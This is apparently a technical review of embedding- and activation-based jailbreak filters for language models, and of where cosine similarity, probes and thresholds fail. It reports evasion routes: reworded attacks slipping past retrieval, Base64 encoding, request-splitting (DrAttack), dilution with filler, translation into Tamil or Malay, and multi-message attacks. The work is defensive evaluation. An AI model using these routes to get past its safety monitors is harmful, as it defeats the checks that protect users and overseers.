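With a library of only harmful examples, reversals mostly cause false alarms, since the opposite of a harmful request is usually harmless. If the library also holds safe examples, reversals can also cause harmful requests to be missed. If the worried user's request is in the library with the label "safe", it will be among the nearest neighbours of the harmful request and may make that request more likely to be labelled safe.

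### Training encoders on negated sentences

If contradictions are rare in the training data, an obvious remedy is to add more. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) fine-tuned MPNet, a popular encoder, to place each sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. Most of the negations were simple ones or antonym swaps.

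Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used more varied examples. They started with ordinary sentences, such as one about a yellow and black plane flying in the clouds, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of them six times. Four rewrites negated the sentence in different ways:

- with "not" on the verb
- with a word such as "no" or "never"
- with a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less"
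- with an opposite word, as in "the yellow plane is grounded"

The other two hedged it with phrases such as "reportedly" or "it is not entirely clear". After removing rewrites that had changed too much, the researchers had 31,000 sentences. They grouped each sentence with every combination of one hedged and one negated version, which made 248,000 triples. They then trained MPNet on these triples with the usual contrastive loss, treating the hedged version as the correct match and the negated version as an incorrect one.

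In their example about global warming, "Global warming is real" had a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" before training, and 0.78 with a sentence stating there is no doubt it is real. After training, the first cosine fell to 0.39 and the second rose to 0.85.

Truong and colleagues compared their encoder with the original MPNet and with the earlier negation-trained version. Higher scores are better on every test.

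| Test | MPNet | Anschütz and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| Average of four negation tests | 32.1 | 46.4 | 54.2 |
| Retrieval | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 56.8 | 57.1 |

NevIR consists of pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. An encoder gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct document first for both queries, so random guessing would score 25%. The original MPNet scored far lower because an encoder that overlooks negation tends to prefer the same document for both queries, which makes it get the pair wrong.

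The improvement is large, but an encoder that gets 41% of these pairs right still handles negation poorly. The training may also be wrong for a drift guard, because it trains the encoder to place hedged sentences close to the original, and the researchers' list of hedging words includes "should". The encoder could become even less sensitive to a change from "must" to "should". Frias mentions this training data as a possible way forward, but anyone who tries it would need to test weakened obligations separately.

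### Reweighting an existing encoder

Cao instead leaves the encoder as it is and changes how much each number in an embedding counts, on the reasoning that encoders already represent negation but spread it unevenly over the dimensions. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) offers some independent support. It found that cosine similarity was a poor test of whether language models distinguish synonyms from antonyms, because the difference lies in particular internal activations.

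A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so it is possible to calculate how much each dimension contributes. Cao takes a set of sentences, each with a paraphrase and a negation. For dimension k, let vₖ be its average contribution to the cosine with the paraphrase minus its average contribution to the cosine with the negation. After dividing all these values by the largest one, the method gives each dimension the weight

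wₖ = exp(a·vₖ) / Σ exp(a·vᵢ)

and multiplies the embedding by the weights. The constant a controls how strongly the weights favour dimensions that help with negation. If a dimension adds 0.03 to the cosine with paraphrases and 0.01 to the cosine with negations, it gets more weight than a dimension that adds 0.02 to both.

In the test with simple negations, the eight encoders' average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.9%. The gain was larger on SemAntoNeg, where an encoder must pick the right paraphrase from three sentences that combine negations with antonyms, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy there rose from about 59% to 74% with only 200 training examples, and 1,000 examples added little more.

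The weights don't transfer well between kinds of negation. Weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 percentage points. A safety team would therefore need examples of each kind of reversal it expects. Cao did not separately test changed quantities or weakened obligations. The method's main advantage is that a team can apply the weights only where negation matters and use the original embeddings for everything else.

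### The cost to retrieval

That separation is useful because training an encoder to notice negation makes it worse at finding relevant documents. In the table above, both negation-trained versions of MPNet lost about a sixth of their retrieval score. Truong and colleagues traced most of the loss to the negated examples. Training on negations alone lowered the score on a smaller group of retrieval tasks from 48.5 to 30.9, while training on hedged sentences alone left it almost unchanged at 48.8.

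Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*. They trained two versions of each of four encoders. They trained one version on about 100,000 ordinary examples of questions with relevant and irrelevant passages, and the other on the same kind of data plus about 24,000 pairs of sentences with nearly identical wording but different meanings. Some pairs differed by a negation, some by swapped roles (as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog"), and some by a reversed spatial relation.

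The researchers then measured retrieval on tasks that neither version had trained on. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Encoder | Ordinary training | With near-identical pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
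| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

In return, the encoders gave lower cosines to negated and spatially reversed sentences, but they still did not clearly separate sentences with swapped roles.

Ralev and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the limits of a single vector. An encoder that keeps texts on one topic close together has less room to separate those with different meanings. Adapting an argument from work on image captions, they claim that any fixed threshold must accept some altered sentences or reject some true paraphrases. Their argument for text is informal, and their experiment may exaggerate the loss in retrieval performance. In the extra examples, the correct match for each sentence was an exact copy, so the encoder learned to push away small edits without being shown real paraphrases of the same sentence. That could teach it to treat any difference in wording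 as important. Training took only about four minutes per configuration, and this setup may partly explain one encoder's very large loss. But the two earlier attempts, which used real paraphrases or hedged sentences as correct matches, also reduced retrieval performance, so some trade-off seems likely with current methods.

One alternative is to keep an ordinary encoder for the search and check its results with a second model. The second model receives a grid of cosine similarities between every token in one text and every token in the other. A simple rule that matches each token with its closest counterpart and averages the scores improved the ranking of search results but still gave altered sentences nearly perfect scores. A small neural network trained on the whole grid distinguished the altered sentences much better, because the grid preserves word order.

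A model that processes both texts in full can do better still. The language model Llama-3-8B scored 74 on NevIR without special training, compared with 41 for Truong and colleagues' encoder. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested many systems on that benchmark and on ExcluIR, whose queries exclude something, such as a search for Dutch flowers other than tulips. Only models that process the query and document together did reasonably well on both, and even the best performed worse than humans. Training on one benchmark did not reliably help with the other. Frias similarly saw repairs work on one set of instructions and fail on the next, so a team that adds a second model should test it on reversals that someone else wrote.

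## Rewordings of one request that score as unrelated

A request can keep its meaning when someone rewords, translates, shortens or lengthens it, or adds other text around it. Each of these changes moves its embedding, sometimes far enough that a filter or a leak search misses the match.

### Vocabulary and style

*Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) reports cosines of about 0.62 to 0.78 between mathematical statements and their paraphrases by language models. The researchers took these scores as a sign that the paraphrases had kept the original meaning. A leak search with a threshold of 0.8 would have classed the same pairs as non-matches. The score alone can't show which reading is right, because it falls when the wording changes as well as when the meaning does.

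Rankings are more robust to paraphrase than fixed thresholds are. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase nine English collections of text pairs that people had rated for similarity, then measured how closely the ranking by cosine still followed the human ratings. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, five encoders lost between 1.7 and 5.1 points on average. Larger encoders were no more robust. The smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 encoders lost 4.2 points and the largest lost 5.0. Some of the loss may reflect changes in meaning, because a model judge rated the paraphrases 4.26 out of 5 for similarity to the originals.

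A change of style has a similar effect. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested a small encoder on texts that each appear in several styles. Two versions of the same text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.79, but 98.8% of the nearest neighbours retrieved for a text were versions of that text. A threshold of 0.8 would probably have rejected many of these correct matches. The search was fairly easy, however, because the other texts had different content. It would be harder in a library full of requests on one dangerous topic.

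Many recent encoders accept a short instruction from the operator describing the task, and the wording of that instruction also affects scores. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tried about 40 versions of the instruction for each of 11 tasks. The standard deviation of an encoder's benchmark score was typically 2% to 6% of its mean, but reached 30% to 45% for some encoders on some tasks. A team that edits the instruction should therefore recompute its stored embeddings and choose its threshold again.

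### Length

Adeola also had a language model write longer versions of 8,327 short texts without adding or removing facts. The originals averaged 116 words and the rewrites 574. The average cosine between an original and its rewrite was 0.827, compared with 0.992 for a near-copy with one wrong fact. The difference between the two scores was 0.12 for the quarter of rewrites that grew least and 0.22 for the quarter that grew most.

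Lengthening only one text lowers the score, but lengthening both can raise it, even if the texts are unrelated. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* cuts the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and compares different comments. With the encoder BGE, the average cosine was 0.452 at ten words and 0.612 at 150. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore count a typical pair of long comments as similar, but not a typical pair of short ones. With MPNet, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, so the problem depends on the encoder.

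*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports that no single number in an embedding correlated with length strongly enough to change the cosine much. But the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2 over 4,410 examples, where chance alone would give about 0.015 if the examples were independent. Many weak correlations can also add up, so this is not good evidence that length has no effect.

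### Surrounding text and truncation

A request inside a longer text shares its embedding with everything around it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, worked out the effect for an idealised encoder that simply averages the embeddings of k sentences. If c is the average cosine between the sentences, their result implies that the average cosine between a sentence and the whole text is

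√[ (1 + (k − 1)c) / k ]

With one of their encoders, random sentences had a cosine of about 0.4 with each other. A sentence would then score 1 against itself, 0.84 against a text containing it and one other such sentence, and 0.68 against a text containing it and nine others. A sentence absent from the ten-sentence text, but with a cosine of 0.4 to each sentence in it, would score 0.59. Dilution thus shrinks the gap between present and absent sentences from 0.6 to 0.09.

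Real encoders show the same tendency, though they don't average sentences so simply. Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences from scientific papers, embedded the result as one text and compared it with each sentence. The more varied the sentences were, the further the combined text's embedding was from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

The position of added text also affects similarity scores. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, added meaningless filler to documents and compared the new embeddings with the originals. When filler made up 20% of the text and came at the beginning, the average cosine similarity was between 0.82 and 0.98, depending on how the encoder represents word order. With the filler at the end, it was between 0.96 and 0.999. The researchers suggest that encoders give more weight to the beginning because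 developers usually cut off the ends of long training texts.

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) measures how this affects search. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had a retrieval score (nDCG@10, scaled to 100) of 85.2 when the answer to a question began within the first 100 characters of a passage, and 71.1 when it began after the first 500. NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 lost only about two points, so the weakness isn't universal.

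Truncation is more severe than dilution. Encoders accept a limited number of tokens, and software often drops the rest. In Adeola's tests the limit was 1,024 tokens, and 16.8% of the long rewrites exceeded it. If the part that matters comes after the cut, it doesn't affect the embedding, so no threshold can catch it. Splitting the text into pieces, as leak searches do, avoids truncation and reduces dilution, but gives a long innocent text more chances to match something in the library.

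### Language

*LionGuard 2* (2025), which describes a content moderation system for Singapore, compares sentences from an English safety benchmark with their machine translations. The table gives the average cosine similarities for four multilingual encoders.

| Encoder | Malay | Tamil | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 0.759 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 0.809 | 0.696 | 0.740 |
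| BGE-M3 | 0.797 | 0.641 | 0.692 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.645 | 0.351 | 0.661 |

Tamil scores lower than Malay with every encoder, so one threshold would treat speakers of the two languages differently. The comparison between encoders is less certain because the table doesn't give the scores of unrelated sentences.

The problem remains when entries are ranked by cosine. Most of the multilingual systems in *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) returned documents in languages other than the query's less often than they would have if results were spread evenly across languages. In a library with entries in several languages, a Tamil request could therefore retrieve Tamil entries on other subjects ahead of an English entry that matches it.

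### A paraphrase attack on a layered filter

A missed match does less damage if another check covers the same request. *GuardrailAgent* describes a filter that first compares each request with about 2,400 stored attacks. If none is close enough, a second tool compares the request with written summaries of known attack methods. A third check examines the model's response.

The researchers reworded 1,440 attacks to try to defeat the first check. Of these, 232 (16.1%) fell below the retrieval threshold. The second check stopped 184 of those and missed 48 (3.3% of all the attacks), and 20 (1.4%) succeeded.

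The original attacks had done better, with 6.9% passing both input checks and 4.9% succeeding. The researchers suggest that rewording an attack to avoid retrieval can also weaken whatever made it work. That could explain the drop in successful attacks, but not why fewer got past the second check.

The original results also suggest that rewording affected retrieval less than the 16.1% implies. About 99 of the original attacks had passed both input checks, so they must already have scored below the retrieval threshold. If they stayed there, rewording moved at most 133 others below it.

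The second check could help because it examined every request that the first had let through, whereas the judge in a leak search examines only what the search retrieves. The extra checking takes time, however, and GuardrailAgent's input checks took 6.8 seconds per request on average. The test also provides little evidence about whether an attacker could reword a request to defeat all the checks together.

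### Comparing a model judge with similarity

*From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou, 2026) shows how often a judge and a similarity score can disagree, though its subject is pharmaceutical manufacturing, not safety. The researchers asked a system 505 technical questions about a drug company's development reports. A language model judged whether each answer was correct, and an encoder measured the answer's cosine similarity to a reference explanation. The researchers split the similarity scores at the median for each of four groups of questions.

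| Judge's verdict | Above median similarity | Below median similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 232 | 196 |
| Wrong | 22 | 55 |

The count of 196 correct answers with low similarity is mostly a result of using the median as the cutoff. About half of the answers have to fall below the median, and the judge rejected only 77, so even a perfect similarity score would have put at least 174 correct answers in the lower half. If similarity had been unrelated to correctness, the expected number would have been about 213.

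The 22 wrong answers with high similarity make up 29% of all wrong answers. That share would be about 50% if similarity were unrelated to correctness. Similarity therefore helped to identify wrong answers but missed many of them. Most of the 22 came from the harder questions, which either compared two documents or gave no hint of where to look.

The same language model wrote the answers and judged them, so the judge was not independent. A human expert reviewed the 74 questions on which the judge's verdict differed from the result on a multiple-choice version of the test, and attributed four of the differences to errors by the judge.

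### Why a lower threshold is not enough

Lowering the threshold would catch more reworded requests, but it would also flag more legitimate ones. In the model of topic, action and wording, with the same values as before, a completely reworded harmful request scores 0.7 against the stored original. A legitimate request on the same topic scores 0.6 plus up to 0.3 for shared wording. Any threshold that catches the reworded request therefore also flags every legitimate request on that topic that scores at least 0.1 for shared wording.

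Diluting the reworded request with unrelated text makes the choice of threshold harder. If the unrelated text contributes as much to the embedding as the request does, the score is divided by √2 and falls from 0.7 to about 0.49. A threshold low enough to catch the diluted request flags every legitimate request on the topic, including those that share no wording with the stored request.

Adeola's data show a similar conflict in a real encoder. In 99.6% of cases, the encoder scored a near-copy with a wrong fact higher than a faithful rewrite. A threshold low enough to accept most of the rewrites would also accept nearly all the near-copies.

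How low to set the similarity threshold depends on what happens after a match. In a leak search with a model judge, only missed matches do lasting damage, because the judge can reject false ones. A low threshold and a long list of candidates, up to the number the team can judge, therefore make sense, since some semantic duplicates score far below the usual cut-offs.

Duplicate removal calls for a higher threshold, because a team can still find a missed repeat later and allow for it in its error bars. LionGuard 2 sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the cosines between neighbouring texts in its training data. This adjusts to an encoder's range of scores, but it also treats about 5% of the neighbouring pairs as duplicates, whether the data contain many repeats or none.

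If a filter has no second check, both kinds of error are harmful. If a slower check examines the requests that the filter flags, the operator can lower the threshold and send more requests to it. If the slower check examines everything that the filter lets through, as in GuardrailAgent, the operator can keep the threshold high and use the filter only for close matches.

### Partial remedies

#### More versions of each example

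A library could store several paraphrases of each harmful request, so that a new wording is more likely to be near one of them. GuardrailAgent provides indirect evidence for this, because its developers added attacks the filter had missed, not deliberate paraphrases. Its input-side detection rate rose from 3.3% with no stored examples to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. The gains were largest for attacks built on fixed templates and much smaller for two methods that rewrite each attack repeatedly, which are closer to free rewording.

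More entries also mean more false matches. The full GuardrailAgent system flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, most of them everyday tasks. One flagged prompt was a request for a day's itinerary in Rome. It matched a request for a travel itinerary that the system had stored from a public collection of attacks. Adding paraphrases of a mislabeled entry like that would create more false matches, so a team should check an entry's label before paraphrasing it.

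#### Translating before comparing

Translating each request into the library's language removes one source of distance, but it adds translation errors and can't make up for the lack of a similar example in the library. In the codebook study, English requests unlike anything in the library got past the filter almost as often as their translations did. Translation would help more with attacks that resemble examples in the library.

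*LionGuard 2* gives some reason for caution about machine translation, although its developers translated training data, not incoming requests. When they added Malay and Tamil translations of the same texts to a classifier's local English training data, its F1 score on one Tamil benchmark fell from 50.9 to 23.1. A team that wants to translate requests should test the whole process on text by native speakers, including slang and sentences that mix languages.

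#### Changing the encoder

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that an encoder trained to match paraphrases won't necessarily place a question near its answer. A team can therefore choose an encoder suited to the changes in text it expects, but making an encoder less sensitive to wording has drawbacks.

Adeola retrained the small encoder to place each long rewrite closer to the original than the altered copy was. The average cosine with the original rose to 0.982 for the rewrites and fell to 0.949 for the altered copies, but the rewrite scored higher in only 29.4% of cases. Some altered copies now scored much lower, which pulled down their average, while most still scored slightly higher than the rewrites.

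The average cosine between different styles of one text also rose, from 0.79 to 0.956. But the share of correct neighbours fell from 98.8% to 88.4%, because unrelated texts had moved closer together too. The retrained encoder would work better with a threshold meant to ignore style than in a search through a large library.

For requests that reach a second stage, a model that reads both texts together can also correct for where the relevant text appears. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, three such models scored about the same wherever the answer appeared in the passage.

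## Classifiers trained on embeddings and model activations

An embedding may contain the information a filter needs even when cosine similarity obscures it. In the toy model with p = 0.6, q = 0.1 and r = 0.3, the requested action makes up only a tenth of the embedding's squared length, so topic and wording largely determine cosine similarity. If harmful and harmless actions point in opposite directions within that tenth, a score that ignores everything else would be √0.1, or about 0.32, for each harmful request and −0.32 for each harmless one. A threshold of 0 would then separate them perfectly. Whether a classifier trained on real embeddings learns such a score depends heavily on its training examples.

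### Measuring distance and fitting a boundary

A distance rule compares a new text with stored examples and treats all the numbers in an embedding alike. A fitted classifier instead learns a weight for each number from labelled examples of both classes. Logistic regression, the most common kind, computes

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

where x is the embedding, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until harmful examples get probabilities near 1 and harmless ones get probabilities near 0. Subtracting the average safe embedding from the average unsafe one, as Kadadekar did in reverse, is a simpler way to choose w.

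Ahmed and colleagues tested both kinds of rule on the same embeddings. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the labels of the five closest training prompts, caught 86.0% of harmful prompts, with an AUROC of 0.969. Logistic regression, which fits a boundary, did slightly better, catching 94.7% with an AUROC of 0.984. Both rules used examples of harmful and harmless prompts, which the codebook filter lacked. Having those examples probably matters more than whether a rule uses distances or a fitted boundary.

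### Reflex-Guard

Those results come from Reflex-Guard, the filter that Ahmed and colleagues built on BGE-small, a general-purpose encoder with 33 million parameters. The filter first decodes any text written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It then converts the prompt to 384 numbers and passes them to one of seven classifiers. It caught all 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, but only 7% when the researchers switched the decoding off.

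The classifier that caught 95.9% of harmful prompts combines many small decision trees. The 38 milliseconds in the paper's summary is the time for a different classifier and excludes some overheads. For the most accurate classifier, the paper gives two average times, 53 and 70 milliseconds. Both are well below the 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, but Ahmed and colleagues took that figure from earlier work instead of running both systems on the same hardware.

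The test was easier than it sounds. Every harmless prompt, in training and in testing, came from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, so a classifier could score well by flagging anything that doesn't look like AlpacaEval. The harmful prompts were sensibly drawn from different sources, with Anthropic's red-team data used for training and three other collections for testing. However, about 800 of the harmful test prompts were in Bengali and none of the harmless ones were, so a classifier could identify them by their script alone. The test also used JailbreakBench's harmful requests without their harmless counterparts.

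Even on this material, logistic regression wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, only about one in 58 flags would be correct.

The filter did worst on DrAttack, which splits up a harmful request. It caught none of the 60 examples at the default threshold of 0.25 and all of them at 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.03. That can't be true of the harmless prompts in their main test, because the classifier's precision there implies that about one in 20 scored above 0.25. We therefore don't know how many harmless prompts would be flagged at the lower threshold.

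### Encoders trained on safety labels

A better general-purpose encoder won't necessarily be better at grouping harmful prompts by category. Kim and colleagues took 939 harmful prompts in 12 categories, such as privacy leaks and disinformation, and counted how many of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours belonged to its own category. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did worse on average than the smallest Sentence-T5 encoder, despite its strong results on general benchmarks.

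Developers can train an encoder directly on safety labels. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* describes a version of MPNet trained to place harmful prompts close together, whatever their topics, and far from harmless ones. Because a shared topic no longer identifies which prompts belong together, this training encourages the encoder to represent features other than topic. The detector clusters the prompts in each class, then compares a new prompt's distances to the nearest harmful and harmless cluster centres.

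The extra training raised this detector's accuracy by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points on four datasets. It also nearly closed the gap between logistic regression and the distance rule. On the retrained embeddings, they were 94.4% and 94.1% accurate on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and 82.2% and 80.5% accurate on BeaverTails. Cosine similarity therefore works well enough when the encoder has learned the distinction that the filter has to make.

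However, some of what the encoder learned was specific to its dataset. The researchers tested each detector on the other datasets without retraining it, in 12 combinations. On average, logistic regression flagged 47.3% of harmless inputs and missed 16.7% of harmful ones, while the distance rule flagged 32.6% and missed 26.1%. When the detectors were trained and tested on WildGuardMix, these error rates were all between 5% and 7%.

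Zhang and colleagues join the ordinary embedding to a second one, taken from the internal states of Qwen3Guard, a model that Alibaba trained to detect unsafe text. They argue that texts on similar topics can differ in risk, so risk needs a separate embedding. If each half has length 1, the cosine between two joined embeddings is the average of the cosines of the halves. Suppose a question about stealing a car in a video game and one about stealing a real car score 0.9 in the ordinary half and 0.2 in the safety half. Their joint score is 0.55, so they would no longer match at a threshold of 0.8.

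This helped to separate XSTest's safe and unsafe questions, but the benefit may not carry over to pairs that are closer in topic.

### The Entanglement Wall

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, July 2026) tested closer pairs using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Probes are attractive because the model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds little more than one multiplication and one addition per activation value.

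Schwarz built one probe for each of five open models:

1. Record the model's activations on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday requests from Alpaca.
2. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. A new request's score is the product of its activations with this direction.
3. On a second set of 200 requests, choose the layer that separates the classes best, and set the threshold so that about 95% of the harmful requests exceed it.
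4. Apply the probe and its threshold, unchanged, to matched pairs.

Each pair contains a request for a harmful action and a request for legitimate work on the same topic, such as analysis, moderation or authorised defence. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled each one. The 450 pairs are divided into four sets, and the main results come from a set of 70. The "broad" column below covers 320 more AdvBench requests and the 250 safe questions in XSTest.

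| Model | AUROC, broad | AUROC, pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94.3% | 68.6% |

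The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe questions. A team that checked for false alarms only on XSTest would have approved all five probes, including the two that blocked 69 of 70 legitimate requests.

#### Correct pairs without a common threshold

The probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair higher than its partner, but no single threshold worked well for all the pairs. Four invented requests show how this can happen.

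| Request | Score |
|---|---|
| Deploy ransomware | 0.9 |
| Analyse ransomware | 0.7 |
| Forge a doctor's note | 0.6 |
| Check whether a doctor's note is genuine | 0.4 |

In both pairs, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one. But a threshold of 0.5, which catches both harmful requests, also blocks the ransomware analyst's request, and a threshold of 0.8, which allows the analyst's request, misses the forger's. The AUROC is 0.75 because the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons. Mentioning ransomware raises the score of any request. Subtracting each topic's average would solve the problem here, but a filter receives requests one at a time, without the score of the matching harmless version.

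Schwarz also tried adaptive thresholds, chosen on some of the matched pairs and tested on the rest. The average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked) was still between 22.9% and 32.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Before the test, Schwarz had set criteria for calling a result an "Entanglement Wall", including a clear loss of AUROC and a persistent error of this kind. Three of the five probes met all the criteria. The two Qwen probes did not, mainly because their results were too uncertain to show that the error exceeded 20%.

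#### More flexible classifiers

Taking the difference between two averages is a crude way to fit a classifier, so Schwarz also tried logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a small neural network on the same activations and the same AdvBench and Alpaca examples. At their own transferred thresholds, these classifiers blocked no more than 21.4% of the harmless requests in the 70 pairs but caught only 20.0% to 67.1% of the harmful ones. Logistic regression ranked requests better, with AUROCs of 0.799 to 0.893. The choice of classifier mostly determined which kind of error was more common.

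A likely explanation is that AdvBench and Alpaca differ so much in subject matter that a classifier can separate them without representing the requested action. Schwarz's word-count control supports this. Two classifiers that saw only the frequencies of words or short character strings had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 pairs, which is close to guessing.

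#### Training on matched pairs

Schwarz then trained classifiers on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the others, using activations from three of the models. AUROCs rose to 0.980–0.995, and the average error fell to 3.6–11.4%. Classifiers trained on the 70 pairs also reached AUROCs of 0.930–0.982 on two of the other sets. So the activations contain information that separates the requests, which the first probes had not used.

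But the two word-count classifiers also recovered when trained on matched pairs, reaching AUROCs of 0.954 and 0.955. A classifier trained on ordinary sentence embeddings from the small encoder MiniLM reached 0.908, with an average error of 20.0% compared with 12.1% for the whole-word classifier. Schwarz found no sign that activations improved predictions once a text-only classifier was available.

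These results only partly support the defender's reply. The embedding contains much more information than cosine similarity captures, but on these pairs it probably recorded the difference less well than the words themselves did. The success of word counts also suggests that the language models worded the harmless requests differently, perhaps using certain verbs mostly in those. A classifier that learned these differences in wording would do worse on real users' requests. Success on another set doesn't rule this out, because all four sets were drafted in similar ways and had the same reviewer. An automated check with GPT-5.6 matched 94.2% of Schwarz's labels but rated the framing of the two requests as similar in only about 72% of pairs.

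A team without matched pairs can still improve on the first probes. Schwarz fitted new probes on about 3,000 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, using methods that reduce the influence of directions in which all requests vary widely. On the 70 pairs, these probes caught 87.1% to 97.1% of harmful requests and blocked 12.9% to 25.7% of harmless ones. On the other three sets, they caught only 56.2% to 90.7% and blocked 5.0% to 14.0%. The gain could come from the more varied data, the fitting method or the way the requests were formatted, because Schwarz changed all three at once.

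### Performance at deployment thresholds

Researchers can test a classifier's threshold on harmless requests about dangerous topics or on ordinary traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read the internal signals of language models. The tests, run in November 2026, covered four models and 12 families of jailbreak, with false positives limited to 1% and 5%.

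One of the detectors was a logistic-regression probe trained on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. When the researchers set its threshold for 5% false positives on Dolly, a collection of written instructions, it flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. They then reset the threshold using prompts from real users. The table gives the probe's average results over the 12 jailbreak families.

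| Model | AUROC | Caught at 1% limit | Caught at 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% |

None of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average at the 1% limit, even though the highest average AUROC was 0.962.

The averages hide families that a detector misses almost completely. Suppose every prompt in a family scores above 93% of harmless requests and below the other 7%. The detector's AUROC on that family is 0.93, but a threshold that allows 5% false positives catches none of the family, while one that allows 8% catches all of it. MTK, a detector that tracks how a prompt's nearest stored examples change from layer to layer, came close to this on Llama 2. At a false-positive rate of 5.4%, it caught 11.4% of SAA, a family of prompts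 that wrap a request in a fixed template and add a suffix. At a rate of 7.6%, it caught 100%.

Adding examples of the missed attack can improve detection of that attack but weaken detection of others. MTK relies on 800 stored harmful prompts, and Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of them with prompts built like SAA. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

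A threshold can also fail when the unit of text changes. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* tests attacks spread over several messages. Its logistic-regression classifier flagged 10.7% of harmless examples when it scored each one as a complete prompt. When it applied the same threshold after every message, it flagged every harmless conversation at least once. The distance rule, applied to the accumulated messages, flagged 22.0% of harmless conversations and missed 4.2% of harmful ones.

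These results are a strong reason to report the share of each attack family that a classifier catches at a fixed false-positive rate, measured on traffic like the service's own. An operator also needs a separate false-positive rate for harmless requests about dangerous topics.

### Training classifiers to state the intent

A classifier can also read the text itself. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to write out the user's goal before classifying the request as harmful or harmless. They aimed to keep alarming words or an attacker's cover story from determining the classification.

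A trained classifier first selected difficult prompts, those to which it gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Annotators then described the intent behind each prompt in one sentence and labelled the prompt, producing 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. The annotators agreed only moderately on the labels (a Cohen's κ of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their labels matched the source dataset's for 72% of prompts. Much of the remaining error in safety classification may therefore come from disagreement about the right answer.

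The most successful method was reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, an intent and a label, and receives the reward

R = R_format × R_label × R_length × R_intent

The terms are multiplied, so a wrong label makes the total zero, however good the description is. A second language model sets the last term by comparing the stated intent with the human one. The table gives F1 scores on XSTest, on ToxicChat's real conversations, and averaged over five benchmarks.

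| Classifier | XSTest | ToxicChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 0.904 | 0.516 | 0.749 |
| Trained to copy human intents and labels | 0.908 | 0.664 | 0.792 |
| Rewarded for correct labels | 0.904 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
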